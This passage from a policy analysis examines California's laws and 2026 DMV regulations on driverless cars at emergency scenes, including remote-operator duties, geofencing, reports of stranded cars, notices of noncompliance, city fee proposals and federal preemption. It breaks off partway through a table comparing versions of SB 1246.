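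AB 1777 also would not have guaranteed help for the ambulance on its way to Natoma Street. The new law would have required Waymo to answer the 5:28 call within 30 seconds, but not to send anyone. Patrick Rabbitt, the fire department's deputy chief of operations, told the supervisors that remote operators sometimes cannot move a stalled car. If they could not move this one, the crew would still have had to move it themselves or wait for a field team, which had no deadline to arrive.

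The law also did not address hundreds of cars needing help at once. It did not require companies to have a minimum number of remote assistants, plan for a citywide failure, suspend service, or tell the city when they had suspended it. SB 1246 later added duties for fleetwide failures.

AB 1777 has no fines, so Waymo would not have had to pay anything even for the clear violation. The company would have had to certify its compliance the next time it asked the DMV to expand its territory, but the DMV had approved its latest expansion on November 21, a month before the blackout.

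## The April 2026 DMV regulations

The DMV had been rewriting its 2018 rules for more than a year when San Francisco lost power in December 2025. It approved the new rules on April 28, 2026. They add AB 1777's duties toward emergency officials to the permit rules, so the DMV can act against a company that neglects those duties. Companies must also report cars that get stranded in traffic, and the DMV can now limit a company's fleet, territory or hours without shutting the company down. The regulations do not create a fine or require a company to send anyone to a stalled car.

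The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.8 of its regulations contains the rules for deployment, which includes paid service. These rules often refer to the testing rules in Article 3.7, for which the DMV issued a separate *Order to Adopt*. Sections whose numbers begin with 227 are testing rules, and those beginning with 228 are deployment rules.

### Drafts and revisions

The DMV published an early draft on August 30, 2024, the day the Senate passed AB 1777. It made its formal proposal on April 25, 2025, took written comments until June 9, and held a hearing in San Francisco on June 10. The DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* lists vehicle makers, technology companies, local transport agencies, and privacy and consumer advocates as attendees. As in 2017, the list does not include fire or police departments.

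Two revisions followed. The DMV took comments on the first from December 3 to 18, 2025, and on the second from January 21 to February 5, 2026. The blackout came two days after the first of these periods closed. By then the DMV had already softened much of what it had proposed in April:

| Subject | April 2025 proposal | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency areas | Closed to autonomous vehicles until the agency that sent the message reopens them | The company tells its fleet to leave or avoid the area for as long as the official specifies |
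| Retrieving stopped cars | The company describes its staff numbers, their locations and response times | The company describes staff roles and responsibilities |
| Moving a car by hand | Every company must let officials do it | Only if the car has an override system |
| Remote assistants | A DMV permit for each person | Training, certification by the company and a driver's license |
| Interaction plan | Review and resubmit every quarter | Review at least once a year |
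| Reports of stranded cars in deployment | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Answers to the DMV's questions | Fixed deadline | "Reasonable time" |

The DMV gave its reasons in a new *Final Statement of Reasons*, separate from the 2018 document of the same title. It agreed with commenters that the proposal went further than AB 1777 on emergency areas and overrides. That alone isn't a decisive reason, because section 38750 lets the DMV set any equipment and performance standards it considers necessary for safe operation. The DMV had better reasons on overrides. Vehicle design is a federal matter, and a firefighter may have no way to drive a car built without a steering wheel or pedals. Some commenters also feared that people would misuse published instructions for taking over a car.

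The change on retrieving cars looks worst in hindsight. Commenters objected that response times and staffing vary with operational needs, so the DMV dropped the requirement to state them. They do vary, but a company could have given a range or a target. No other provision would have made companies state a retrieval time in writing. The DMV published the text without the requirement 17 days before a stalled Waymo car blocked the ambulance on its way to Natoma Street.

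### What changed after the blackout

The DMV changed almost nothing in the emergency provisions when it modified the regulations a second time. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Second Modified Regulatory Text* (2026), which goes through the rules section by section, records no further amendments to the interaction plan, the duties of remote staff, the notices of noncompliance or the DMV's power to restrict a permit. The hotline and geofencing duties are in the section on deployment applications, where the DMV changed only the wording on safety cases, the documents in which companies argue that their vehicles are safe.

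Two changes did affect reports of stranded cars. Companies testing driverless cars had to start reporting in late August 2026, 120 days after the regulations took effect. Companies with deployment permits got fixed quarterly reporting dates. Both changes were administrative, and neither was a response to what had happened on December 20.

The DMV may have left the rest alone for a practical reason. Police could not issue notices of noncompliance until the department finished its regulations, and most of AB 1777's other duties were due to start on July 1. Reopening the emergency provisions would have meant another round of comments. Still, the department had a month between the blackout and the second revision and did not restore the response times it had just deleted.

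### A longer plan for fire crews

The 2018 interaction plan had eight items. Section 227.42(i) now lists 15, and section 228.08(c)(4) requires the same plan for a deployment permit. The most useful additions for a crew are these:

- how to tell whether anyone is in the car and help them out, including where rescuers can and cannot cut the body;
- any unusual hazards in putting out a fire in or near the car;
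- how to drive or otherwise remove the car from the roadway, with or without the company's remote staff, and how to tow it;
- how to use the car's voice link, and a telephone number reserved for emergency officials.

The regulations also require every plan to explain how to switch off the self-driving mode and how to confirm that it is off. The 2018 rules required companies to explain how to switch it off only "if possible". A plan still needs instructions for immobilizing a car by override only if the car has an override system.

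A plan must also describe the car's marker lamps, if it has any. Senate Bill 480, passed in 2025, allows autonomous vehicles to carry turquoise lamps that show when the self-driving system is on. The lamps provide part of what firefighters lost when the Senate took the visible signal out of AB 1777. But they are optional, and a crew could not tell from a lit lamp whether a stopped car is about to move.

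Companies must review the plan at least once a year and update it based on incidents with first responders. At least 10 business days before driverless testing begins, they must send the plan's web address to every police and first responder agency in the area. Before changing how first responders should deal with the car, they must send the new plan to the DMV and the California Highway Patrol, but they do not have to send it to local fire departments. The DMV dropped that requirement to avoid confusing the departments, but a department seems more likely to be confused if it keeps using an old plan.

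The testing rules go further on training, requiring a company to regularly train first responders in its area, including on what to do when a car has stopped in a traffic lane and cannot continue. The company must give the DMV the course outline and the dates and agencies of past sessions, so the DMV can see which fire departments it has missed. The company must also certify that its system is designed to detect and respond to active emergency vehicles as section 21806 requires. An earlier version would have required the system to identify the emergency vehicles of every agency in the area, but the DMV agreed with commenters that the car's response matters more than whether it can identify the agency.

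The deployment rules repeat the requirements for the plan and for training on the override, but not for the wider program of regular training. A company normally goes through driverless testing first, so local fire departments should have had some training by the time paid rides begin. But new firefighters join every year, and the deployment rules do not guarantee them a course.

### Who answers the call

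Section 228.08(c)(10) makes most of AB 1777's duties part of the application for a deployment permit. From July 1, 2026, a company applying for a permit or a larger territory must certify that it meets these duties, including the 30-second limits for the emergency line and the voice device.

The DMV also put the geofencing duty on the list, which closes the gap in AB 1777's own certificate.

The regulations also give the DMV more ways to respond between applications. Section 228.24(a)(10) lets the department suspend or restrict a permit if a company fails to comply with any of the deployment rules. But the drafting is loose. The hotline duty appears in a list that applicants certify, so a company that got its permit before July 2026 might argue that it never certified that duty. AB 1777 still binds the company, but the grounds for suspension mention violations of section 38750 and not of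 section 38751, which contains the bill's duties. The grounds for refusing an application cover both sections. The DMV's authority is therefore clearest when a company applies to expand.

The wording about staff has a more practical weakness. AB 1777 requires a "remote human operator" to answer. The regulations require "remote operations support personnel", which the DMV defines to include customer support and dispatching as well as remote assistants and remote drivers. The person who answers must know the car's situation, but a separate item covers stopping or moving the car, and it requires only that the company have staff who can do so. On that wording, a customer service agent with a map could pick up within 30 seconds and then transfer the call. San Francisco's fire officials had complained of this in 2023. The statute is stricter and prevails over a regulation, so a company that relied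 on the looser wording would be taking a risk.

San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, asked the DMV to make companies show they were meeting the standard by reporting each month how many emergency calls they connected within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes. The adopted rules don't require these reports. The omission is hard to defend after the blackout, when the city could not document how long its dispatchers had been on hold. A company presumably has those figures in its phone records, but has to share them only if the DMV asks.

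### Remote assistants and remote drivers

The new rules replace the single role of remote operator from the 2018 rules with two roles, remote assistant and remote driver. Section 228.06 applies the same standards in testing and deployment.

For both, the DMV adopted AB 1777's list of abilities, such as immobilizing the car or moving it as an official directs, and added the ability to follow first responders' instructions. It kept the statute's troublesome "or" between the abilities. Both must also be able to bring the car to a controlled stop and keep it there.

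A stronger duty applies during a traffic stop or vehicle inspection, when remote staff must obey police commands and may not move the car unless an officer tells them to. This partly makes up for the absence of a driver who could obey an officer's orders. The duty does not cover orders from a fire captain, or from a police officer at a fire where nobody is conducting a traffic stop.

Remote drivers need a DMV permit. They can have no more than one point on their license, no at-fault crash with an injury or death in the previous three years, and no drunk-driving conviction in the previous ten. The DMV had also proposed permits for remote assistants, but dropped the requirement because assistants do not drive and staff turnover would have made individual permits a burden on the companies.

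Remote assistants still need a valid driver's license, but section 227.40 does not require one from California or any other American state. Companies must record the jurisdiction of issue, which suggests that the DMV expected licenses from elsewhere. An assistant working abroad with only that country's license would appear to qualify. For someone who confirms that a car may cross an intersection, knowing local traffic law probably matters more than where the license came from. The rules require training on the self-driving system, the company's tools and when to pass a problem on to someone else, but they do not specifically mention California traffic law.

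A company must tell the DMV how it decides how many remote assistants to have on duty, a relevant requirement because Waymo's assistants could not keep up with requests during the blackout. But the regulations set no minimum number, and a company may satisfy the rule by describing a method that works only on ordinary days. The company's safety case must also describe response times for remote help, delays in the connection to the car, and how the company tests its incident response plans, such as by simulation or dry run. The regulations don't require the company to invite the local fire department to those exercises.

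### When an emergency area reopens

The geofencing procedure, including the two-minute deadline, comes from AB 1777. The argument during drafting was about how a geofencing order should end. In April 2025 the DMV proposed to keep autonomous vehicles out of an area until the agency that had sent the message allowed them back, as defined in its *Initial Statement of Reasons*. Under the adopted text, an official sets an initial duration and can extend it. The DMV explained that the first version was inconsistent with AB 1777, which does provide for an initial duration and extensions.

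Under both versions, officials control how long robotaxis must stay away, but the results differ if a busy dispatcher forgets to update the order. Under the proposal, robotaxis would have stayed away too long and the company would have lost some fares, whereas under the final rule the order expires and they may return while hoses are still in the street. A fire captain can't know in the first five minutes how long a fire will last. The regulations set no maximum, so the obvious remedy is for dispatchers to choose a generous period at the start.

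The DMV's announcement is misleading here. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says autonomous vehicles may not enter the area "for the duration of the incident" and that any already inside must leave. That is much closer to the April 2025 proposal than to the adopted rule, which requires the company to send an instruction. If a car drives into the area anyway, the company may have complied with the two-minute rule, although the car may have broken section 21707, the ban on entering the block around a fire.

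The announcement also warned that violations could lead to permit restrictions or suspension. That applies to a company that fails to send the instruction to its cars. If a car receives the instruction and disregards it, the DMV would probably have to base any restriction or suspension on the traffic violation or on a finding of unreasonable risk.

### Reports of stranded cars

From 2018 to 2026, a company whose car blocked a fire engine without hitting it did not have to tell the DMV. Section 228.36 changes that for paid service. Companies must report every immobilization, which in outline means that a driverless car has stopped in a traffic lane and a person has to drive it or retrieve it. Each entry, under section 227.58, must include:

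- the date, time, coordinates, vehicle identification number and speed limit;
- how many minutes the car stood before a person drove it;
- what the company tried first, and who or what finally moved the car;
- whether the car was blocking an active emergency vehicle or a police or fire station;
- whether it was interfering with an active emergency scene;
- whether it was on rail tracks;
- whether other cars from the same company were stranded and blocking a lane within 50 meters.

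The list resembles San Francisco's complaints from 2022 and 2023. The last two items would have covered the Cruise car that stopped across the light rail tracks at Carl and Cole streets and the five Cruise cars that stalled together on Mission Street. The DMV added those two items, along with the ones on emergency vehicles and emergency scenes, after commenters asked for data clearly relevant to safety.

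Along with these reports, the DMV requires quarterly figures on miles driven. With both, it can calculate how often a company's cars get stranded per mile. Mileage figures would have helped explain the rise in San Francisco's complaints in 2023. However, the rule requires totals by vehicle, not by city, so calculating a rate for San Francisco alone would take more work.

At the same time, the DMV ended its disengagement reports, which recorded how often someone switched off the self-driving system during testing. Companies argued that drivers often do this for routine reasons. The change makes sense for emergency scenes, because disengagement counts were little use for tracking incidents such as an empty car stopped in front of a fire station.

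The new reports have a large gap. The *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that an immobilization involves manual intervention, meaning that a person drives the car or, if it has no controls, a remote driver takes over. A car that waits ten minutes for a remote assistant's advice and then drives on by itself would not seem to count. On this reading, Waymo would have had to report at most 64 of its 1,593 stops during the blackout. But the report form lists "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" among the ways a stranded car may leave, so the DMV may want companies to report some stops that end with a remote assistant's help. The DMV should clarify which stops count, because a car that blocks an ambulance for ten minutes does the same harm however it starts moving again.

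Companies must file quarterly reports on March 31, June 30, September 30 and December 31. Because these are the last days of each quarter, a car stranded on one of them is hard to include in the report due that day. Companies that only test driverless cars report monthly, about two weeks after the month ends. The first full quarter after the DMV approved the regulations ran from July to September 2026.

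### What happens to a notice of noncompliance

Since July 1, 2026, police have been able to issue notices of noncompliance under section 228.42. An officer who pulls the car over must give their name and department and either leave the notice with the car's registration papers or hand it to a company employee who comes to the scene. If there is no traffic stop, the officer has 72 hours to send copies to the company and the DMV.

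The second rule partly addresses the California State Assembly's concern that police do not have to send the DMV a copy of the notice. Under the rule, police must send one if they have not stopped the car. After a traffic stop, the DMV still depends on the company to forward the notice.

The company has 72 hours to do so. If the officer reasonably believes the car's driving was a danger or potential danger to others, the officer can shorten this to 24 hours by marking the notice for priority review. Driving into a street where firefighters are working would presumably qualify.

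Both periods start when the company receives the notice, not when the officer writes it. Companies asked for this because a notice may arrive by mail, and the DMV agreed. The *Final Statement of Reasons* adds that a company that never receives a notice has not broken the rule. That is fair for lost mail, but a notice left in an empty robotaxi may stay there until someone at the depot looks for it. The company's remote staff would normally know about the traffic stop at once, but the regulations do not make clear whether knowing about the stop counts as receiving the notice.

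After a notice, the DMV can request much more than the form contains, including video and audio from the start of the stop to the end of the encounter. It can also request the state of the sensors, the car's speed and acceleration, the software's braking and steering commands, and footage showing which objects the system was tracking. If a car didn't follow an officer's hand signal, these records could show whether the software failed to detect the officer or detected the officer but misinterpreted the signal.

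### Still no fine

Under the new rules, police give companies the notice that AB 1777 created, which carries no fine and no court date. The DMV's announcement said police could "cite" companies for moving violations, and its *Final Statement of Reasons* calls the notice a "citation" in one place. The DMV's wording encouraged the headline of ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*, which gave many people their first account of the rules.

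The regulations give the notice more force than the statute did. AB 1777 did not specify what would happen if a company failed to forward a notice. That failure now breaches the deployment rules, and the DMV can suspend or restrict the company's permit for it. A notice is also one of the listed reasons for the DMV to demand preliminary information about an incident, and the DMV can act against a company that doesn't respond.

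Labor groups complained in 2024 that a human driver would get a ticket where a robotaxi company got a polite letter. That remains true of any single violation. For a pattern of violations, the DMV's power to reduce the size of a company's fleet could cost the company far more than many tickets would. But at every stage after it receives a notice, the DMV chooses whether to act, however many notices it has received.

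The public may also find it hard to learn how the system is working, because section 228.42 does not require the DMV to publish or count the notices. When the DMV requests data, section 227.74 requires companies to provide a version without confidential business information, and the public records law may allow the DMV to release that version. A city that wants to know how many notices police have issued since July 1 could ask its own officers first.

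The DMV can also ask a company for information after a credible report from a local agency or a member of the public, or one on a "publicly accessible" platform. The subjects it may investigate include "emergency response interactions," so a fire department can start an inquiry without waiting for a police officer to see a violation, provided the DMV takes up its report.

### Restrictions short of a suspension

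In 2023 the DMV could only ask Cruise to halve its fleet. Section 228.22 lets the department order a company to reduce the number of cars it runs each day, the hours they run, or the areas, road types and weather in which they drive. The department can also require a safety driver or other staff member in the car. The section's list of restrictions is not exhaustive.

The regulations call these "incremental enforcement measures", the phrase Phil Ting used in his March 2024 draft of AB 1777. The Legislature took them out of the bill, but the DMV has adopted them under the powers it already had. That seems legally sound, because section 38750 has let the department limit the number of vehicles since 2012.

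The DMV can impose a restriction in two ways:

| | With notice | Immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the company | 30 days | None |
| Grounds | Ten, including a breach of the deployment rules, misleading information and an unreasonable risk | Nine, including misrepresented safety information, an open federal recall and an "imminent hazard" |
| Time to request a hearing | 10 days, for a hearing before the order takes effect | 5 days, for a hearing within 21 days of the request |
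| While the hearing is pending | The DMV must postpone the order if it has not decided in time | The order stays in force |

An imminent hazard exists when someone is substantially likely to suffer a severe injury, or to have one worsen, unless the DMV acts before it can finish investigating. Including worsened injuries matters at emergency scenes because a robotaxi that delays an ambulance usually does not injure anyone but can make an existing injury worse. The DMV would still have to show that this was likely to happen again soon, and one blocked ambulance might not prove that.

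Blocking an emergency vehicle is still not a ground in its own right. Section 228.22 is worded broadly, but the only issues at a hearing are the grounds in section 228.24. If a company's cars repeatedly blocked fire crews, the DMV would have to prove an unreasonable risk or point to a rule the company had broken.

Two of the deployment provisions, on unreasonable risk and on immediate restrictions, mistakenly refer to a company's "testing" on public roads, apparently because the DMV copied them from the testing rules. A company could argue that these provisions do not cover paid service. The DMV can avoid the problem by relying on a separate clause, section 228.24(b)(9), which refers to "deployment" and allows an immediate restriction for an imminent hazard.

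To get a restriction lifted, the company sends the DMV data describing how it has fixed the problem. The department must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. Companies had complained that they had no clear way to resume normal operations after a penalty, and this process gives them one. The process includes no deadline for the DMV's decision and no role for the city where the trouble occurred.

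If these rules had applied in August 2023, the DMV could have ordered the cut in Cruise's fleet instead of requesting it, and kept it in place until the company showed that its cars had improved. Cruise could have contested the order at a hearing, which it could not do with a request. The rules would also have allowed the DMV to act earlier, during the months when the fire department was filing reports and nobody had yet been hurt. It is less clear whether the DMV would have done so, because the rules leave that decision to the department, and it waited during those months.

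### The freeway bar of November 2026

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, but its cars were still running on city streets a week later.

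The bar matches a measure in section 228.22 that reduces the types of road on which a company may drive. The DMV could impose such a limit after 30 days' notice for a breach of the deployment rules, or immediately for an imminent hazard. The regulations do not show which power the state used. An immediate order against Waymo would stay in force during any hearing, but the DMV might have to postpone an order it had announced in advance.

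Either way, the 2018 rules did not provide for this kind of partial restriction. The state kept the cars off one kind of road and let the rest of the service continue, and by Waymo's account it did so before anyone was hurt. In 2023, by contrast, the DMV asked Cruise to reduce its fleet only after one of its cars had collided with a fire truck.

Officials could not have used an emergency geofencing message to keep the cars out, because a planned construction closure is not a sudden and unexpected event. The car that tried to pass the highway patrol was more like the problem at fire scenes, because officers were physically holding back traffic and the car had no driver for them to stop. An officer who saw it could have written a notice of noncompliance, but no city could have sued Waymo for a penalty.

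## Proposals for city fines, and the federal warning of July 2026

Cities have little power over robotaxis because California sets traffic rules statewide and state agencies issue the permits. From 2024 on, city officials and a state senator tried to change this. They first asked for a say over whether the cars could operate, and later proposed charging companies for the trouble their cars caused. In July 2026 the federal government also complained about driverless cars at emergency scenes, though its plans could limit what California may require.

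### The code sections that limit cities

Section 21 of the Vehicle Code makes the code "applicable and uniform throughout the state". A city may not pass an ordinance on a subject the code covers, or charge its own fine or fee for a violation, unless the code expressly allows it. Section 21806 already requires drivers to yield to a fire engine, so San Francisco can't pass its own version with a higher fine for robotaxis.

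The code does leave some subjects to cities. For example, they can restrict parking under section 22507 and close streets for parades and similar events under section 21101. Those powers don't help when a car stops in front of an ambulance.

Cities don't control robotaxi permits either. The DMV's power over them comes from section 38750 of the Vehicle Code and the CPUC's from section 5381 of the Public Utilities Code, according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance. For taxis, section 53075.5 of the Government Code requires cities and counties to regulate service by ordinance. A city can therefore license a taxi company but not Waymo.

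Cities have some influence through permits and the property they own. In May 2023 Mark Gleason, a retired Teamsters official, appealed a permit that would have let Waymo use a private parking garage in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Standard's *San Francisco supervisors tackle robocars, hotels, street safety* (2023). Waymo also needed approval to carry passengers to and from San Francisco International Airport, which the city owns. A city could presumably attach conditions to such approvals, but it has almost no power to penalize the company it would be bargaining with.

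### Senate Bill 915

Dave Cortese, who later wrote SB 1246, introduced SB 915 on January 9, 2024, according to SFCTA's *Resolution Supporting California State Senate Bill No. 915* (2024). Under the bill, a company would still have needed approval from the DMV and the CPUC, but it also could not have started service in a city or county until the local government passed an ordinance authorizing it.

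SB 915 would also have let local governments regulate fares and the number of robotaxis, and let local police enforce traffic laws against the companies, according to California Insider's *Local governments one step closer to regulating autonomous vehicle rollouts*. San Francisco, which had asked the CPUC in 2023 to limit fleet size and been refused, could have set the limits itself.

Supporters relied heavily on the comparison with taxis. A motion before the Los Angeles County Board of Supervisors described the bill as patterned on the law requiring taxi companies to hold a local permit, and as a way to protect pedestrians, passengers and other vehicles. Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass had complained to the CPUC in November 2023 that cities like hers had "little to no input" and were already seeing harm. Cortese complained that the state had allowed testing without addressing cities' safety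 concerns or giving police a way to ticket the cars for moving violations. Connie Chan and four colleagues on the San Francisco Board of Supervisors proposed a resolution supporting the bill.

The main argument against a local veto is that a robotaxi trip can easily cross from one local authority's area into another's. California has hundreds of these authorities, as companies told the DMV in 2017. San Francisco's airport is in San Mateo County, so a company with permission from only San Francisco or only San Mateo County could not have driven passengers between downtown and the terminal. A council could also refuse permission for reasons unrelated to safety, such as protecting taxi drivers' jobs.

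The comparison with taxis is strongest on fares and fleet size, which affect traffic on local streets. It is weaker on safety, because all of a company's cars run much the same software, and each city council would have had to judge that software without the DMV's staff or data. At emergency scenes, the bill's value would have depended on each city's ordinance and how the city enforced it.

SB 915 passed the Senate, but the Assembly Committee on Transportation never sent it to the full Assembly. The same committee approved AB 1777 that year. Its members were evidently willing to give companies new duties toward fire crews, but not to let each city decide whether the companies could operate.

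Local officials kept asking for a say over robotaxis. After a Waymo ran over a well-known neighborhood cat in the Mission District in October 2025, San Francisco Supervisor Jackie Fielder planned to ask the state to let counties vote on robotaxis (Johns, 2025, *San Francisco supervisor calls for new robotaxi rules after neighborhood cat killed*). On September 14, 2026, San Diego's council voted unanimously to urge state leaders to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars can operate (Voice of San Diego, 2026, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*). Two weeks later Newsom signed SB 1246, which lets cities sue over blocked emergency responders but gives them no say over permits.

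### The fee that San Francisco proposed

On July 4, 2026, three days after AB 1777's emergency duties took effect, San Francisco held a fireworks show over the Golden Gate Bridge. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reported that dozens of Waymo cars stalled and held up traffic, including transit shuttles. Some of the cars ran out of battery. Mission Local's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) reported that other stalled robotaxis then blocked the tow trucks that came for them. AB 1777's geofencing orders do not cover planned events like this one.

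A week later, Chan announced that she was working on legislation to charge companies when an autonomous vehicle "causes a false emergency report or impedes emergency response". The headline of ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) called the charge a fine, but Chan called it a "cost recovery fee". She did not give an amount.

Unlike a fine, which is a punishment, a cost recovery fee repays the city for what it spent. Under the state constitution, a local fee that exceeds the city's reasonable costs generally counts as a tax, which needs voter approval. Chan's fee would therefore have to stay close to what a delayed crew or a wasted trip costs the city. For a ten-minute delay, the fee would probably be small for a company of Waymo's size and much lower than the $10,000 in SB 1246.

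Section 21 is the bigger legal problem. It rules out local fees, as well as fines, for violations of matters the Vehicle Code covers, including failing to yield to a siren. The city could argue that it is billing for a service, not a violation. That argument looks stronger for false reports, such as a 911 call about a passenger who turns out to be asleep, than for a car that blocks a fire engine. Neither Chan's statement nor the mayor's comments to ABC7 addressed the issue.

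The city does have records it could base a fee on. Mariano Elias of the fire department told ABC7 San Francisco that officers had written 31 internal reports about autonomous vehicles, and GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026) dates them from April 2025 onward. That is about two a month, compared with about eight a month in 2023. The drop could mean that the cars behave better, which is what Mayor Daniel Lurie told ABC7, or that firefighters have become less likely to report problems.

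Elias also described fire engines that had come nose to nose with a Waymo. The car detects the siren and stops, and the engine cannot get past. Firefighters can scan a QR code on the car to report the problem, but he said this works only some of the time.

ABC7's report includes no response from Waymo to the fee. Chan's office said the city attorney was drafting the legislation, which the office hoped would take effect before the end of the year. Chan was still working on it on July 28, according to The Voice's *San Francisco officials back robotaxi federal bill following Waymo incidents* (2026), and was also asking for a full account of how the cars had affected emergencies. By early December there were no reports that she had introduced it. She had also asked the city attorney to draft robotaxi legislation in May 2023, so a delay would not be surprising.

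On July 16 Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary, Toks Omishakin, that companies should have to show they can handle large crowds and changing traffic before they operate at major events. A Waymo spokesperson replied that the company had successfully supported the NBA All-Star weekend and World Cup games. Mission Local found that neither the DMV nor the CPUC had responded publicly to the mayor by July 28.

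### The federal letter of July 8

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles sold in the United States and can order recalls. Four days after the fireworks, its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless cars. In the letter, NHTSA (2026) reported "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders" over the previous several months. Some cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had failed to recognize flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

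Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", safety engineers' term for a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situations it encounters. He added that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases", a common excuse for such failures. If a company's software regularly fails in an ordinary situation, NHTSA has a stronger case for treating the failure as a safety defect and seeking a recall.

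NHTSA made few concrete demands in its letter. It expected developers to work on the problem immediately and said it would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. The letter named no companies or incidents, defined no standard for how a car should behave, and set no deadline for fixes, although the headline of The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* said they were due by the end of July.

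Morrison pointed out that human drivers who get in the way of first responders can face fines and even jail. Those penalties come from state traffic law, which NHTSA does not enforce. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) found it unclear how the agency would punish a company for the same conduct. NHTSA's usual tool is the recall, which for a robotaxi often means a software update. Waymo had recently recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed, according to Transport Topics (2026). A recall can correct a fault across a whole fleet, which a city fine cannot do, but it does not repay a city or clear a blocked street.

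A week after the letter, Morrison still said the meetings would take place in the coming weeks. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) lists a package of measures that NHTSA announced on July 30. The agency allowed Zoox, whose robotaxis have no steering wheel, to deploy up to 2,500 of them a year for two years. It began a three-year, $5 million partnership to develop a national performance standard for autonomous vehicles. It also opened a public docket for its first new guidance since 2017, on subjects that include emergency responders and remote assistance. None of these measures set a deadline or a penalty for blocking first responders, and guidance is not binding.

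### When federal law overrides a state rule

The new performance standard matters for California because federal law limits state vehicle standards, an issue a committee had already raised over AB 1777. Under the Vehicle Safety Act (49 U.S.C. § 30103(b)), a state standard must be identical to any federal standard on the same aspect of performance. Where no federal standard exists, the clause leaves the state free to act.

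Federal law can also override a state rule that doesn't directly overlap with a federal standard, if the rule gets in the way of what the standard was meant to achieve. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit that faulted a carmaker for leaving out a driver's airbag. The federal standard deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and the lawsuit would have taken away that choice.

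States keep their traditional powers over traffic rules, driver's licenses and vehicle registration. With an ordinary car, these are fairly easy to separate from vehicle design, because the state regulates the driver and the federal government regulates the machine. But a robotaxi's software is part of the machine and also does the driving. The DMV's 2026 rules require a company to certify that its system is designed to detect and respond to emergency vehicles. This requirement enforces a traffic law, but a court could also see it as a performance standard.

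California's rules about a company's staff, such as a duty to send a technician, are therefore safer from being displaced by federal law than its rules about equipment in the car. The Assembly Committee on Transportation warned in June 2026 that federal law might displace parts of SB 1246, and thought it unusual for the highway patrol to set design requirements for an override. The Legislature later narrowed the override clause, partly for this reason.

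As of July 2026, NHTSA had only begun work on performance standards for autonomous vehicles, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*. If a future standard covers how a car must react to sirens or fire scenes, California will have to match it or drop its own requirement on the same point. A strict federal standard could help fire crews in every state, but a weak one would prevent California from requiring more of the cars themselves.

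### The proposals in Congress

Congress could go further and override state rules on how companies operate. In a July 22, 2026 letter, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for something close to this, a voluntary pilot program for autonomous vehicles "with preemptive authority to avoid a patchwork of State laws". A company that joined could presumably avoid any state rules the program replaced, possibly including California's permit conditions. But Duffy was only requesting legislation, and his letter did not specify which state laws the program would override.

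The House transportation committee had already approved the BUILD America 250 Act, a bill to renew federal transport funding that includes a framework for autonomous commercial motor vehicles. Under federal law these are mostly trucks and buses, so the framework would not cover an ordinary robotaxi. The existing funding law was due to expire on September 30, so lawmakers had a chance to add other autonomous vehicle provisions to the bill.

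Kevin Mullin, who represents parts of San Francisco and San Mateo County in the House, proposed a bill about autonomous vehicles at emergency scenes. He announced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act on July 28 with Lurie and the city's fire chief. He and other officials cited incidents including one in Austin, Texas, where a Waymo had blocked authorities responding to a mass shooting.

The bill has the same time limits as AB 1777 for answering an emergency hotline and acting on a geofencing notice. A notice could last up to 72 hours. Companies would also have to give first responders a guide to their vehicles and update it within five days of an important change. NHTSA would have two years to write minimum standards for how the cars must support emergency crews. Unlike AB 1777, the bill attaches civil penalties to these duties, under the federal law that already punishes violations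 of the Vehicle Safety Act.

Fischer describes the geofencing notices as a tool for emergencies, but The Voice reported that cities could also use them for major events. The Voice's version would have covered the July 4 fireworks.

Fischer's summary mentions no clause that would override state law, and GrowSF describes the bill as a federal baseline. California could probably keep its telephone and staffing rules under such a law, but the minimum standards NHTSA would have to write could still displace state requirements for the vehicles. Tiffany Moore, Waymo's head of federal policy, told Mission Local that minimum guidelines would give companies and first responders a consistent framework. She did not say whether Waymo supported the bill.

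## How SB 1246 changed between March and September 2026

SB 1246 began as a bill about crash recorders. When Dave Cortese introduced it on February 19, 2026, it would have required autonomous vehicles to keep sensor data from the 45 seconds before and after a collision. The 2012 statute requires only the 30 seconds before. The bill would also have let the DMV hold some hearings online. LegiList's summary of that version contains nothing about emergency scenes. California legislators often file a minor bill before the February deadline and amend it to add the main provisions later.

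Cortese added the substance of SB 1246 on March 24, according to FastDemocracy's record of the bill. He chaired the Senate Transportation Committee and held an informational hearing on autonomous vehicles the same day. The new text covered how many remote staff a company needed, where they worked, how fast a technician had to reach a stalled car, and what controls the car had to have. The version Newsom signed left out most of these requirements.

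| | March 24 | May 18 | June amendments | Passed August 30 and signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote staff to robotaxis | 1 to 3 | 1 to 5 | No ratio | No ratio |
| Licensing and location | All remote staff and technicians in the United States with a California license | Same | U.S. license for remote drivers and technicians | Remote drivers only: in the United States, with a license valid in California |
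| Technician's arrival | Within 10 minutes | Immediate dispatch, with a maximum time set by the DMV | Immediate dispatch, with DMV guidelines | Same, with guidelines due by July 1, 2028 |
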